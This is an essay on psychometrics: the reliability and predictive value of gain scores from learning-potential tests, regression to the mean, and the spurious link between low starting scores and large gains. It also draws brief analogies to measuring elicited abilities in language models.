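# Learning-potential gain scores: their reliability, what they predict, and what follows for measuring elicited abilities in language models

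## Tests that include teaching, and the scores they yield

A learning-potential test is an ability test that includes teaching. An examiner measures what a person can do alone, gives help, and measures again. The examiner then treats the improvement, or the level the person reaches with help, as a sign of how much that person could learn. Psychologists developed these tests over the twentieth century, mostly for children whose ordinary scores seemed likely to understate their ability, such as children from poor homes or children tested in a language they barely spoke.

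A static test is an ordinary test, taken once without help or feedback. A dynamic test includes standardised help or teaching, so that the examiner can score how the person responds to it. Elliott, Resing and Beckmann (2018), in *Dynamic assessment*, point out that help from the examiner counts as a source of error in a conventional intelligence test. In a dynamic test, the examiner gives help on purpose and records its effect. Elliott and colleagues also distinguish dynamic testing, which focuses on measurement, from dynamic assessment, which focuses on the teaching that follows. Scoring problems arise mainly in dynamic testing.

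### The complaint against ordinary tests

In a 1921 symposium in the *Journal of Educational Psychology*, psychologists described what they thought intelligence was and how they would measure it. According to Embretson (1992), one of them, Walter Dearborn, complained that static tests measure what people already know and not necessarily what they can learn. In *Measuring and Validating Cognitive Modifiability as an Ability*, Embretson tried to answer this complaint with a better test.

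Colvin, another contributor to *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, spelled out the assumption that Dearborn was attacking. He wrote that vocabulary and arithmetic tests call for little ingenuity and reveal the ability to learn only indirectly, through what a person has learned so far. The inference works if everyone who takes the test has had the same opportunity to learn what is in it. Colvin thought this held well enough within a single school, where pupils had had much the same training and those who had learned less presumably had less capacity. His argument therefore supports static tests only where schooling is equal.

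A study of 188 Spanish-speaking pupils in Massachusetts, most of them from Puerto Rican families, shows how badly the assumption can fail. In *Learning Potential Measurement with Spanish-Speaking Youth as an Alternative to IQ Tests*, Budoff, Gimon and Corman (1974) used a vocabulary test to estimate the children's verbal IQ, on a scale where the average for a child's age is 100. The estimate was about 50 in English and about 77 in Spanish, and the children averaged about 86 on the non-verbal part of the same intelligence test. The gap of more than 25 points between the two languages cannot reflect a difference in capacity to learn, because the same children took both versions. American schools had nonetheless been placing many such children in special classes based on their IQ scores.

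By then, Milton Budoff had worked on the problem for a decade. He and Friedman introduced the term "learning potential" to the testing literature in 1964, in work with adolescents whom schools of the time classed as "mentally retarded". Budoff regarded intelligence as the ability to profit from suitable experience, so he concluded that testers should provide some of that experience and observe the result. After his group did this with poor children in special classes, up to two-thirds of them scored in what the testers called the dull to average ranges on non-verbal reasoning problems.

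Historians disagree about who founded testing that includes teaching. Murphy (2008), in *Dynamic assessment precursors*, reports that some credit Alfred Binet, who devised the first practical intelligence test, and others the Israeli psychologist Reuven Feuerstein, a pupil of André Rey. De Weerdt was writing about the "improvability" of schoolchildren in 1927, and by 1930 Kern was using the response to training as an indicator of aptitude. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky is mentioned most often. He called the distance between what a child can do alone and what the child can do under guidance the zone of proximal development. Research on such tests multiplied in the 1970s, and so did the names for what they measure: learning ability, trainability, cognitive modifiability, learning potential. Elliott and colleagues warn that these may not all be the same thing, in which case a test of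 one could succeed where a test of another fails.

### One child's three days, and a test made of hints

Budoff and colleagues taught and tested children in groups. An eight-year-old, for example, would take a set of Raven's Progressive Matrices on the first day, choosing the piece that completes each pattern. This pretest measures how well the child does before being taught.

On the second day, a trainer teaches the children in Spanish for 45 minutes, using puzzles that are not in the test. The trainer projects an American flag with a piece missing, and later geometric designs. The children draw the missing piece before looking at the six possible answers. In some of the harder puzzles, two features change at once. Trainers had noticed that children often worked out one feature and then forgot it while looking for the other, so in this lesson they draw each feature as soon as they find it.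 Pupils take turns choosing an answer and explaining why, and a slide shows the solution so the others can check their own choices. On the third day, the children take the original puzzles again as the posttest.

Children in the first three grades averaged 17.2 correct answers before the lesson and 22.1 after it, which moved them from the 25th percentile for their age to the 67th. That is a striking change for 45 minutes of teaching, but the lesson may not have caused all of it. Every child had the lesson and did the same puzzles twice in three days, so it is unclear how much scores would have risen without the teaching.

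Other versions of the format are quicker and guard against part of this. Embretson fitted a whole session for Air Force recruits into an hour. The recruits had to imagine folding a flat shape into a cube. The help took about ten minutes and consisted of practice items with hinged wooden cut-outs that the recruits could look at while they worked. Embretson rotated three equivalent forms of the test among the groups so that nobody saw the same form before and after the help.

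The other common format gives help during the test instead of in a separate lesson. Dörfler, Golke and Artelt, in *Dynamic Assessment and its Potential for the Assessment of Reading Competence*, call it train-within-test. The child gets help as soon as they make a mistake, and the score depends on how much help they need. A recent example is the Figural Analogies Learning Test, a set of sixteen puzzles that Büchli, Beckmann and Troche (2026), in *Differential Effects of Social and Digital Feedback Interventions*, tried out on Swiss fifth- and sixth-graders. A child who gets a puzzle wrong moves to a practice puzzle that follows the same rules, with four levels of help. After one error, the child learns only that the answer was wrong and tries again. After two, a short video explains the rule the child misapplied. After three, a video goes through all the rules in turn. After four, the child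 sees the solution and has to think about why it is right.

The score is the number of steps the child takes, from 16 for a child who makes no errors to 120, so lower is better. Few children had time to finish, so Büchli and colleagues converted the count to a percentage of the steps possible up to the last puzzle each child reached. The format is appealing because two children with the same static score may need very different amounts of help, one a single prompt and the other every video. But a child who could already do the puzzles also needs no help, and gets an excellent score without having learned anything. Unless the tester also measures where the child began, a count of hints mixes the starting level with the response to teaching. Embretson makes the same objection to interpreting a posttest on its own.

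### Reliability and validity

Testers judge these scores with a few ideas from statistics, which a single invented example can illustrate. A large group of children takes a puzzle test before and after a short lesson. Their mean, or average, pretest score is 100. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread around the mean, is 15. If the scores follow the usual bell curve, about two-thirds of the children score between 85 and 115.

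A child's test score can vary from day to day because of lucky guesses or poor sleep. Test theory therefore treats every score as the sum of a true score and an error. The true score is the average the child would get over many repetitions of the test, and the error is the chance departure from that average on one occasion. *Educational Measurement* (2026) recounts the psychologist Charles Spearman's critical contributions to this theory. "True" refers only to this average, so a child who does not understand the language of the test will have a low true score on it, and repeating the test will not correct that.

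Reliability is the share of the variance in people's scores that comes from true differences between them rather than from error. It runs from 0 to 1, and in the example it is .8, which is decent by the ordinary standards of testing. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, here 15 × 15 = 225. Four-fifths of that, 180, comes from true differences between the children, and the remaining 45 comes from error. The square root of 45 is 6.7, so a single score typically misses the child's true score by about 7 points.

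Testers can't observe true scores, so they have to estimate reliability, usually with correlations. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores go together. It is 1 if they line up perfectly, 0 if one is no help in predicting the other, and below 0 if high scores on one go with low scores on the other. A tester can check how well the items within one sitting agree, or give the test twice and correlate the results. When Büchli and colleagues gave their puzzles as a static test, they got .78 for agreement between items and .71 for the correlation between sittings two weeks apart.

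Both methods are problematic for a dynamic test because they assume that the true score stays constant during measurement, and a dynamic test is designed to change it. Büchli and colleagues make this point about their own learning test. If children's rank order changes between the start and the end, some of the change may be error and some may be the difference in learning that the tester wanted to measure.

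A reliable score can still be useless if it doesn't predict the criterion, the later outcome that the test is meant to predict. Predictive validity is how well the test predicts that outcome, commonly expressed as a correlation between the two. School grades are the most convenient criterion, but Embretson argues that they are a doubtful one because they partly reflect what pupils knew before the course began. A test meant to measure learning should predict learning, so Embretson had recruits work through a computer course on electronic logic gates, a subject almost new to them, and recorded their performance at each stage.

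Elliott and colleagues describe a problem with predicting from dynamic tests that remains whatever criterion is used. They imagine Olivia, who is struggling at school and scores low on ordinary tests, but shows a good deal of untapped potential when helped. If her teaching doesn't change, her potential will probably stay hidden and the dynamic test's forecast will fail. A static test is easier to get right in this case, because it predicts that a child who has done badly under the present teaching will continue to do so. When a dynamic test predicts poorly, the cause may therefore be a flaw in the test or a school that never supplied the help.

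### Four scores from two sittings

Suppose that the lesson in the puzzle test raises the group's mean from 100 to 110, while the standard deviation stays at 15 and the reliability at .8. Suppose also that pretest and posttest scores correlate at .7 and that the highest possible score is 140. Ana scores 80 before the lesson and 98 after it. There are at least four ways to report her result.

Her posttest score is 98, still well below the group's new average. It measures what she can do now, and it is all a teacher needs to decide whether she is ready for harder puzzles.

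Her gain score, posttest minus pretest, is 18, compared with an average of 10. Most people mean this figure when they ask how much a child learned from a lesson.

Her residual gain is her posttest score minus the score predicted from her pretest. She began 20 points below the mean. With a correlation of .7 and equal standard deviations, the best prediction puts her .7 × 20 = 14 points below the new mean, at 96. She scored 98, so her residual gain is 2, and she did only slightly better than other children who started where she did. The same two scores would give a different residual in another group, because the prediction is based on the group's scores.

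Her gain ratio is her gain divided by the largest gain the test still allowed. She gained 18 of a possible 60 points, so her ratio is .30.

The choice between these scores starts to matter when Ana has a classmate. Ben goes from 120 to 128.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Pretest | 80 | 120 |
| Posttest | 98 | 128 |
| Gain score | 18 | 8 |
| Residual gain | 2 | 4 |
| Gain ratio | .30 | .40 |

Ana's gain score is more than twice Ben's, but Ben has the higher residual gain and gain ratio. The calculations are all correct, so we can't settle which child has the greater learning potential without first deciding what the score is for. The gain ratio also depends on the maximum score the test's designer chose. If the maximum had been 160 and the children's scores had not changed, Ana's ratio would be .225 and Ben's .20, reversing their order. Researchers use all of these measures as learning-potential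 scores. The term covers any score meant to show how much a person profits from help, including the categories into which some testers sort children by their results.

Whichever score a tester prefers, two questions follow. The first is whether a gain can be measured consistently, so that a child who seems to profit a great deal from help this week would seem to do so next week as well. Each of Ana's two scores is typically off by about 7 points, and her gain contains both errors. Embretson recalls that by 1970 some measurement specialists were advising their colleagues to avoid gain scores whenever possible. The second question is whether a gain predicts anything that an ordinary test does not. Dearborn's complaint implies that it should, but a century later the review *When, How, and If Intelligence Testing Matters for Academic Achievement* still treats it as an open question whether knowing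 how much support a pupil needs improves predictions of that pupil's grades, test scores or graduation.

People who test language models also take a first score, raise it with better prompts, tools or further training (they call this elicitation), and treat the rise as evidence of a capability the model already had. They too need to know whether the rise would appear again on a second measurement, and whether it predicts anything about the model that the first score did not.

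## Why the difference between two good scores can be a poor score

Ana's gain of 18 points contains the errors of two tests, each typically about 7 points. If she was unlucky by 7 points on the first day and lucky by 7 on the last, luck accounts for 14 of the 18. She could still do nearly everything after the lesson that she could do before it, so subtracting one score from the other removes most of her ability and leaves a small true gain along with both errors.

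### Two errors and a small difference

Write each score as a true score plus an error, and subtract:

gain = (true posttest − true pretest) + (posttest error − pretest error)

The first bracket is the child's true gain and the second is the error in the observed gain. As with any other score, the reliability of a gain is the variance of the true gains divided by the variance of the observed gains.

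In the running example, each test has an error variance of 45. If a child's luck on the two days is unrelated, the gain has an error variance of 90, the sum of the two. The variances add even though the tester subtracts the scores, because bad luck on the pretest inflates the gain just as good luck on the posttest does. The standard error of the gain is the square root of 90, or about 9.5 points, so a child's observed gain typically misses the true gain by about that much.

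Unlike the errors, the true scores largely cancel in the subtraction, because children who were ahead before the lesson are mostly still ahead after it. The covariance of the two tests is their correlation times both standard deviations, or .7 × 15 × 15 = 157.5. Because the errors are unrelated, this is also the covariance of the true scores. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance. Each test has a true-score variance of 180, so the variance of the true gains is 180 + 180 − 2 × 157.5 = 45.

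Observed gains have a variance of 45 + 90 = 135, so the reliability of the gain is 45/135 = .33, even though each test has a reliability of .8.

The same steps work for any pair of tests. Let s₁ and s₂ be the standard deviations of the pretest and posttest, r₁ and r₂ their reliabilities, and c the correlation between them. Then:

reliability of the gain = (s₁²r₁ + s₂²r₂ − 2s₁s₂c) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2s₁s₂c)

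The top line is the variance of the true gains and the bottom line is the variance of the observed ones. If the two standard deviations are equal, they cancel, which leaves a simpler formula:

reliability of the gain = (average reliability − c) / (1 − c)

In the example, the reliability of the difference score is (.8 − .7) / (1 − .7) = .33. If pretest and posttest correlated at only .4, it would be .67.

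| Correlation of pretest and posttest | Standard deviation of true gains | Standard error of one child's gain | Reliability of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| .8 | 0 | 9.5 | 0 |
| .7 | 6.7 | 9.5 | .33 |
| .6 | 9.5 | 9.5 | .50 |
| .4 | 13.4 | 9.5 | .67 |

The error in a child's gain is the same in every row, and only the differences between the children's true gains change. When the correlation is high, the children have kept nearly the same order and the same distances from one another, so their true gains differ little. A tester could therefore use the same test with the same precision in two schools and get a fairly reliable gain score in one and a useless one in the other.

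A reliability of .33 is too low for most comparisons between children. The standard error of the difference between two children's gains is about 13 points, so chance could easily have produced the 10-point gap between Ana's gain and Ben's. If scores follow a bell curve and we pick two children at random, the one with the larger observed gain will truly have gained more about 70% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and comparing two children on a single test with a reliability of .8 would be right about 85% of the time.

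### Cronbach and Furby's case against gain scores

Specialists had been discussing the weakness of gain scores for years, but researchers kept using them. Cronbach and Furby (1970) tried to end this practice in *How We Should Measure "Change"*. Their paper begins by offering better ways to estimate how much a person has truly changed, and ends by advising readers that they will rarely need such estimates.

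The better estimates build on a method by the psychometrician Frederic Lord, who estimated the true gain from both scores, weighted according to their reliabilities and the correlation between them. In the running example, this reduces each child's distance from the average gain of 10 to a third of its original size. Ana's estimated true gain is 12.7 instead of 18, and Ben's is 9.3 instead of 8. The gap between them shrinks from 10 points to about 3. Cronbach and Furby improved on Lord's estimate by adding whatever else the tester knows about a person, such as other test scores, life history or the results of a retention test given a month later.

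Cronbach and Furby also corrected the reliability formula for links between scores, which earlier work on change had overlooked. Two scores are linked if they share a source of error, for instance because the same observer made both ratings or both come from one sitting. They are independent if the conditions of one are unrelated to the conditions of the other. Linked scores usually correlate more highly than independent ones, but they can also correlate less highly. Cronbach and Furby's example of this is reading speed and comprehension measured on the same passage, where a reader who hurries scores higher on speed and lower on comprehension.

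The simple formula can understate the reliability of a gain when the errors in the two scores are linked. Suppose one examiner rates the children at both sittings and misjudges some of them in the same direction each time, which raises the correlation from .7 to .75. The shared misjudgement cancels when the tester subtracts, so the error variance of the gain falls from 90 to 67.5 and its reliability rises to .40. But a tester who put .75 into the simple formula would get .20. For linked scores, the formula needs the correlation between independent measurements in the numerator and the correlation between linked ones in the denominator. A tester who has given one pretest and one posttest knows only the linked correlation. Many dynamic tests yield only that correlation, because they use the same puzzles and the same examiner within a few days.

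Cronbach and Furby's main argument, however, is that researchers can usually answer their questions without calculating anyone's gain. To compare two ways of teaching, they can assign pupils to them at random and compare the posttests, adjusting for the pretest to make the comparison more precise. To find out what kind of person profits most from a lesson, they can ask which characteristics go with a high posttest among people with the same true pretest score, and calculate the answer from the variances and correlations.

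Cronbach and Furby tolerate gain scores only for picking out people who did much better or worse than expected, perhaps to give them special teaching. Even then they reject the raw gain, which tends to overstate the progress of people who started low. They prefer a residual gain that takes account of everything known about the person beforehand, but they are not very hopeful about that either. A child who beats the prediction may have had an unlucky pretest or a lucky posttest, or may have hit on a trick that happened to work, and these explanations are very hard to rule out.

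Cronbach and Furby's last criticism matters most for learning potential. It concerns researchers who define a psychological quality as a difference between scores, such as those who take a gain as a sign of "learning ability". Posttest minus pretest gives the pretest a weight of exactly minus one, which nothing in psychology requires. Posttest minus half the pretest, or some other combination, might be a better sign of learning ability, and only data can show which is best. Cronbach and Furby advise researchers to keep the two scores separate in their analyses and estimate how each relates to the outcome.

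Cronbach and Furby also doubt that a gain means the same thing in different people. Edwin Fleishman had found that people who did well on cognitive tests also did well in the first few trials of physical coordination tasks, but that this correlation later became small. Cronbach and Furby point out that if the correlation falls while the spread of scores stays about the same, the people with high cognitive scores must be gaining less than the others in the later stage. So intelligence is still related to how much people gain at that stage, although the common interpretation was that it had stopped mattering. The high scorers probably gain less because they have already worked out what the task requires, while the others are still working it out. Ana's 18 points could likewise come from learning a new rule in the lesson or from finally understanding instructions that Ben had understood on the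 first day.

These last two objections would stand even if gains were perfectly reliable. Most replies to Cronbach and Furby address reliability but not these two objections.

### The replies, tested with numbers

In 1982, Zimmerman and Williams published *Gain scores in research can be highly reliable*. A year later, Rogosa and Willett used algebra and a worked example to argue against the claim that difference scores are always unreliable, which Willett calls the "standard myth" in the Harvard Graduate School of Education's *Selected Papers on the Measurement of Change*. Their central point, which the table above illustrates, is that the mathematics allows gains to be reliable. Reliability is low when people gain by similar amounts and rises when their true gains differ.

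Williams and Zimmerman (1996) give the fullest version of the defence in *Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?*, where they examine the source of the pessimistic figures. Few researchers had measured the reliability of actual gains. Textbook writers had mostly put assumed values into the simple formula, which requires scores to be equally spread before and after teaching. When the two tests are equally reliable, equal spread gives the lowest possible reliability for the gain. But teaching tends to change the spread. Pupils who know almost nothing about a subject get similar pretest scores, which then spread out as some pupils learn more than others.

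Williams and Zimmerman also objected that the textbook tables varied the reliability of the tests while holding the correlation between pretest and posttest fixed. Random error lowers both, so more reliable tests will also show a higher correlation. The tables should instead have fixed the correlation between the true scores. If that correlation is .2, increasing the reliability of both tests from .30 to .75 raises the reliability of the gain from .25 to .70.

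The running example is less favourable, because its true scores correlate at .875 (.7 divided by .8). Doubling the length of both tests would halve the error variance of the gain, from 90 to 45, if the tester reports scores on the same scale as before. The true gains also have a variance of 45, so the reliability would be .50. Better tests do produce better gain scores, but here, even with twice as many puzzles at both sittings, half the variance in the gain would be error.

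The gain is also more reliable when scores are more spread out after the lesson than before it, but how much more depends on whether the measurement error grows too. Suppose the standard deviation rises from 15 to 20 and the correlation stays at .7. If the error grows in proportion, so that the posttest's reliability remains .8, the gain's reliability rises from .33 to only .39. If the posttest error stays at 6.7 points, the gain's reliability rises to .56, which is still well below the reliability of either test.

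Williams and Zimmerman reach much higher values in some of their illustrations. In one, the pretest has a reliability of .5 and the posttest .9, the true scores correlate at .5, and the posttest scores are ten times as spread out as the pretest scores. The reliability of the gain is then .89. But because the pretest scores vary so little, subtracting them takes nearly the same amount from everyone. Under these assumptions, the gain correlates at more than .99 with the posttest, so giving the posttest alone would provide almost the same information. If the spread instead shrinks sharply from pretest to posttest, the gain ranks children in nearly the reverse order of their pretest scores.

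The defence is most convincing when people respond differently to teaching. For example, Karatoprak Ersen, Lee and Yarbrough (2026), in *Reliability of Difference Scores Obtained From Nested Data*, analysed the answers of 1,517 students to a 25-item questionnaire before and after a statewide programme in the United States. Among students with the same teacher, true scores before and after correlated at only .59, so the students had changed by very different amounts. The reliability of one student's gain relative to classmates works out from their published variances at about .87. This figure is generous, because their analysis counts only the choice of questions as error. Each student answered once before and once after, so the effect of a bad mood on one of those days counts as true change.

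By comparison, for the Swiss pupils who took Büchli and colleagues' puzzles twice without help, agreement between items was .78 and the correlation between sittings was .71. If both sittings were equally reliable and equally spread out, the simple formula gives a reliability of .24 for the difference between them. Nobody taught these pupils anything between sittings, so we would expect little true change. A dynamic test built on such puzzles needs a more reliable difference, which it can get only if the lesson helps some children much more than others.

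Mohiyeddini (2026), in *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research*, gives about the right weight to both sides. He accepts David Trafimow's (2015) defence that a gain can be acceptable if both tests are reliable and true changes vary a good deal relative to error. But he observes that careful researchers tend to create the opposite conditions by giving a stable, well-made test twice within a short time to people who change only modestly. This pushes the correlation between the two scores up towards the test's reliability.

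That describes the usual dynamic test fairly well. Three days and a 45-minute lesson leave little time for differences in children's gains to emerge. Gains are likely to differ more if the test teaches something nearly new to everyone, and teaches it for long enough that some children master it while others don't. Embretson's computer course on logic gates comes closer to this than a lesson on pattern puzzles does, since most children have some idea of how to complete a pattern before the lesson.

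A short interval between sittings makes gain scores more reliable only by linking the errors on the two tests. Williams and Zimmerman argue that some random influences last through both sittings when these are close together. For example, a child who has a cold all week will do badly on both tests, and the effect of the cold will mostly cancel out of the gain. The usual formula ignores these linked errors and so underestimates the reliability of the gain. The size of the correction is hard to know in practice, because two sittings alone don't provide enough information about the errors.

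Willett showed in 1989 that adding one or two rounds of testing can also greatly improve the reliability of measured change. With a dynamic test, however, each extra round also gives practice, which changes what is being measured. An easier improvement is to calculate the reliability of the gain from the individual items. *Estimating Difference-Score Reliability in Pretest–Posttest Settings* reports simulations in which this method was less biased and more precise than the traditional one.

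Few researchers do even the traditional calculation. Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues note that the American *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* call for reporting the reliability of a difference whenever someone interprets it and acts on it. According to Mohiyeddini, the great majority of evaluation studies that rely on differences report neither the reliabilities of their tests nor the correlation between them, so readers can't calculate the reliability of the difference themselves.

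### When everyone gains exactly ten points

Now suppose the lesson adds exactly 10 points to every child's true score. The true gains are identical, so their variance is 0. The observed gains still vary, with a standard deviation of 9.5, but all that variation is error. About one child in seven will appear to have got worse. The reliability of the gain is 0 divided by 90, which is 0.

The average gain is still easy to measure, because the errors of different children mostly cancel. With 100 children, the standard error of the average is 9.5 divided by 10, or .95 points, so the tester can be confident that the measured average is within about 2 points of the true one. This doesn't show that the lesson caused the gain. Cronbach and Furby did not object to using two sittings to measure an average gain. They note that if a researcher estimated every child's true gain and averaged the estimates,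 the result would be the ordinary difference between the two means.

A significance test on the average gain measures how surprising the observed average would be if the true average were zero. Its power is the probability that it will detect a real effect. Overall and Woodward (1975), in *Unreliability of difference scores*, noticed that, oddly, such a test can have the most power when the reliability of the differences is zero.

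To see why, suppose the lesson in the running example adds only 3 points on average and we test 100 children. If every child gains the same amount, the gain scores have zero reliability, the standard error of the average is .95, and the average is 3.2 standard errors above zero. If their gains differ enough to raise the reliability to .33, the standard error grows to 1.16 and the ratio drops to 2.6. At a reliability of .67, the standard error is 1.64 and the ratio is 1.8, which is below the usual threshold of about 2. The differences between children that make a gain score reliable also make the estimate of the average gain less precise. Overall and Woodward (1976), in *Reassertion of the paradoxical power of tests of significance*, added that the effect does not depend on everyone gaining the same amount, since zero reliability is only one end of a continuous relationship.

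Reliability can also be low because the tests are bad, and in that case power suffers too. If the true gains vary as much as they did in the original example but the error variance of the gain doubles from 90 to 180, reliability falls from .33 to .20. Power also falls, because the ratio for a 3-point gain drops from 2.6 to 2.0. Zimmerman, Williams and Zumbo (1993) explain both results in *Reliability of measurement and power of significance tests based on differences*. Reliability depends on the ratio of true variance to error variance, whereas power depends on their sum. Adding true variance therefore raises reliability and lowers power, while adding error variance lowers both.

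Lloyd Humphreys and Fritz Drasgow thought the discussion had moved too far from real data. Their most serious objection, in *Some comments on the relation between reliability and statistical power* (1989), is that the statistical model behind the result is rarely appropriate in psychology. In *Paradoxes, contradictions, and illusions* (1989), they insisted that a powerful test on differences still requires reliable measurement of the outcome itself. *Memory retention following acoustic stimulation in slow-wave sleep*, a meta-analysis of experiments that play sounds to sleeping people, gives their caution some support. It found that the overnight change in how many word pairs people could recall was an unreliable measure of memory, and that low reliability went with lower statistical power.

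Overall and Woodward's result is still arithmetically correct, and it matters to anyone reading a study of a dynamic test. A highly significant average gain is no evidence that the individual gains mean anything, and the average gain can even become more significant as the individual gains become less reliable.

Linda Collins (1996), in *Is reliability obsolete?*, went further and asked whether reliability is the right standard for measuring change. In her example, several people all change by the same amount and the instrument records each person's change precisely, yet the reliability is zero. This happens because reliability concerns differences between people, while Collins was interested in change within a person.

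Williams and Zimmerman agreed with her in *Commentary on the Commentaries of Collins and Humphreys* (1996), but made one small correction. Reliability is zero if there is any measurement error, however tiny, but undefined if there is none, because the formula then divides zero by zero. They added that ordinary test scores have the same problem. If six people all have a true score of 100, and a test measures each to within a ten-billionth of a point, its reliability in that group is still zero.

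Collins's point doesn't justify using the gain as a learning-potential score, because a tester who uses it that way wants to know which children profit more than others, and reliability is the right standard for comparing people. *A Note on Simple Gain Score Precision* (1999) similarly treats reliability as a property of a population and precision as a property of an individual, and it gives low reliability as a reason not to correlate gains with anything else in that population. But a tester has to correlate gains with later achievement to show that learning potential predicts it.

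For a single child, the standard error is more useful than the reliability. Clinicians often ask whether a patient's change is larger than measurement error would be likely to produce, which *Assessing Individual Change Without Knowing the Test Properties* describes as reliable change. By the usual convention, a gain must exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as reliable. In the running example that is 18.6 points, so Ana's gain of 18 points falls just short.

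However, the rule works badly for sorting children. If every child truly gains 10 points, about 18 in 100 will pass it by luck, and the tester will label them "gainers" and the other 82 "non-gainers". The count also depends heavily on the average gain. If the lesson had added 15 points to every child's score instead of 10, about 35 in 100 would have passed. Estrada, Ferrer and Pardo (2019), in *Statistics for Evaluating Pre-post Change*, found in an extensive simulation that statistics about individual change and statistics about average change are closely related, whatever the sample size or the correlation between the two tests.

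## Regression to the mean and gains that nobody learned

Suppose Ana scores 80 and takes a second test three days later, with no lesson in between. The second test has different puzzles but is parallel to the first, meaning that it is equally hard and equally reliable, and each child has the same true score on both. The best prediction of Ana's second score is 84.

Parallel tests correlate at their reliability, here .8. Children who score 80 on one test, 20 points below the mean, therefore score on average .8 × 20 = 16 points below it on the other, even though nobody has improved. Some of the children who score 80 have a true score of 72 and were lucky, and others have a true score of 88 and were unlucky. Far more children have a true score of 88 than of 72, so the unlucky ones outnumber the lucky ones, and their bad luck does not carry over to the second test.

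Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Children like Ana average 84 on the second test, with a standard deviation of 9, so about two in three of them will score higher than they did the first time. Ben, who scored 120, can expect 116, and about two in three children like him will score lower.

Scores regress towards the mean of the group a child belongs to, so Cronbach and Furby recommend estimating true scores within subgroups when these are large enough. If the children at Ana's school average 85 and the test is as reliable there, her predicted score is 81, and the gain expected from regression alone is one point instead of four.

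### Selecting low scorers

A tester looking for hidden potential usually begins with children who have scored badly. Suppose the tester picks everyone below 85, about 16% of the group. These children average 77.1. On a parallel test they will average 81.7, and nearly four in ten of them will score above 85. If a useless lesson came between the tests, the tester could report that it raised scores by 4.6 points and revealed hidden potential in more than a third of the children. The same lesson would seem to lower the scores of children who had scored above 115 by an average of 4.6 points. Anything selected for an extreme score tends to score closer to the mean when retested, including the best of several prompts for a language model.

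Schools had put Budoff's pupils in special classes because of low IQ scores, so some of the gap between those scores and the pupils' later results would have appeared without any training. The rise from Budoff's own pretest to his posttest is better evidence of a training effect. The schools had selected the children on earlier tests, so there is no reason to think they were unusually unlucky on his pretest.

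Other testers can do the same by selecting children on one test and using another as the pretest. The selected children will then average 81.7 on the pretest and, without teaching, 81.7 on the posttest. This removes regression to the mean from the group's average gain, but not from individual children's gains. Within the group, the children with the lowest pretest scores will still tend to have been unlucky on that test, so they will seem to profit most from the lesson.

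### Why low starters seem to gain most

This happens in any group, whether or not anyone selected it. Suppose every child's true score stays the same. Then:

pretest = true score + pretest error

gain = posttest error − pretest error

The pretest error is part of both the pretest score and the gain, with a plus sign in the first and a minus sign in the second. The other parts are uncorrelated, so the covariance of pretest and gain is minus the error variance, or −45. Dividing this by the standard deviations of the pretest (15) and the gain (9.5) gives a correlation of −.32. For any two parallel tests, the correlation between pretest and gain is −√((1 − reliability)/2). This correlation would be the same if the lesson added 10 points to every child's score.

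Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, describe how regression to the mean misled medical researchers. In many trials of blood pressure drugs, patients with the highest initial pressure showed the largest falls, and researchers concluded that the drugs worked better for them. The relationship disappeared under more suitable analyses.

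Researchers who train memory and attention have often made the same inference. Smoleń, Jastrzebski and colleagues (2018), in *Most evidence for the compensation account of cognitive training is unreliable*, cite correlations between pretest and gain of −.81 among 25 adults and −.89 among 20 older adults. They also simulated thousands of studies in which the true gain was unrelated to the true starting level. The correlation between pretest and gain still averaged −.33. Larger samples made this spurious correlation more likely to be significant, and it typically was in samples of 48 or more.

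Such findings continue to appear. *Baseline cognitive status and adherence are associated with cognitive change*, a study of older adults learning a language, reports correlations as strong as −.85 and describes the relationship as robust. *Prognostic factors for cognitive intervention responsiveness in Parkinson's disease* identifies a low starting score as the most consistent predictor of a large gain, but warns that the pattern may be partly a statistical artifact.

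Measurement error alone cannot easily produce a correlation of −.85. If pretest and posttest do not correlate negatively and the posttest scores are at least as spread out as the pretest scores, the correlation between pretest and gain can't be more negative than −.71. A stronger negative correlation means the scores were less spread out at posttest, either because weak starters really caught up or because many people reached the top of the scale.

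### Telling the artefact from a real tendency

In the running example, where pretest and posttest correlate at .7, children with lower true scores do gain somewhat more. The correlation between true pretest and true gain is −.25. A tester can't observe this figure, and four ways of estimating it give four different answers:

| What the tester calculates | If every child gains the same | In the running example |
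|---|---|---|
| Gain against the same pretest | −.32 | −.39 |
| Gain against a second pretest | 0 | −.13 |
| Blomqvist's correction | 0 | −.25 |
| Gain against the average of both scores | 0 | 0 |

Correlating the gain with a second pretest removes the artefact, because that pretest's error is not part of the gain. But the error still makes any real relationship look weaker. In simulations by Smoleń and colleagues, a true correlation of −.57 appeared as −.27, and samples of 28 or 48 were typically too small to detect it. If a child takes both pretests on the same bad day, the two scores share some error and part of the artefact returns.

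Blomqvist's correction adjusts the slope, the change in gain for each extra point on the pretest. If k is the share of the pretest variance that is error, the corrected slope is (observed slope + k)/(1 − k). In the running example, k is .2 and the observed slope is −.3, so the corrected slope is −.125, which corresponds to the true correlation of −.25. If every child gains the same, the observed slope is −.2 and the corrected slope is 0. Chiolero and colleagues simulated the growth of 500 children and found that this method gave the right answer on average if the researcher knew k accurately. Testers often estimate reliability from a single sitting, which counts the effect of a child's bad day as part of the true score. This makes k too small, so the correction removes only part of the artefact.

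The last row is Oldham's method. It gives zero whenever pretest and posttest scores are equally spread out, so it tests whether the scores have converged. *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule* favors comparing the two spreads directly. The children in the running example changed rank, but their scores did not converge. Gains were larger among children who started low and among those who finished high. These two tendencies cancel in Oldham's method because it compares each child's gain with the average of their pretest and posttest scores.

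So the −.25 correctly describes who gained, but it is poor evidence that the lesson suits weak pupils. Untaught children whose abilities drifted up and down over the same period would show the same pattern. A tester has to compare taught with untaught children to learn whether the lesson causes the pattern, and in the simulations this comparison typically succeeded only with 300 people. Smoleń and colleagues prefer a statistical model that uses two different tests on each occasion to estimate the correlation between true scores. It did well even with 28 people, but they had generated the data to fit the model, and real data will fit it less well.

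### Practice effects and the untrained retest group

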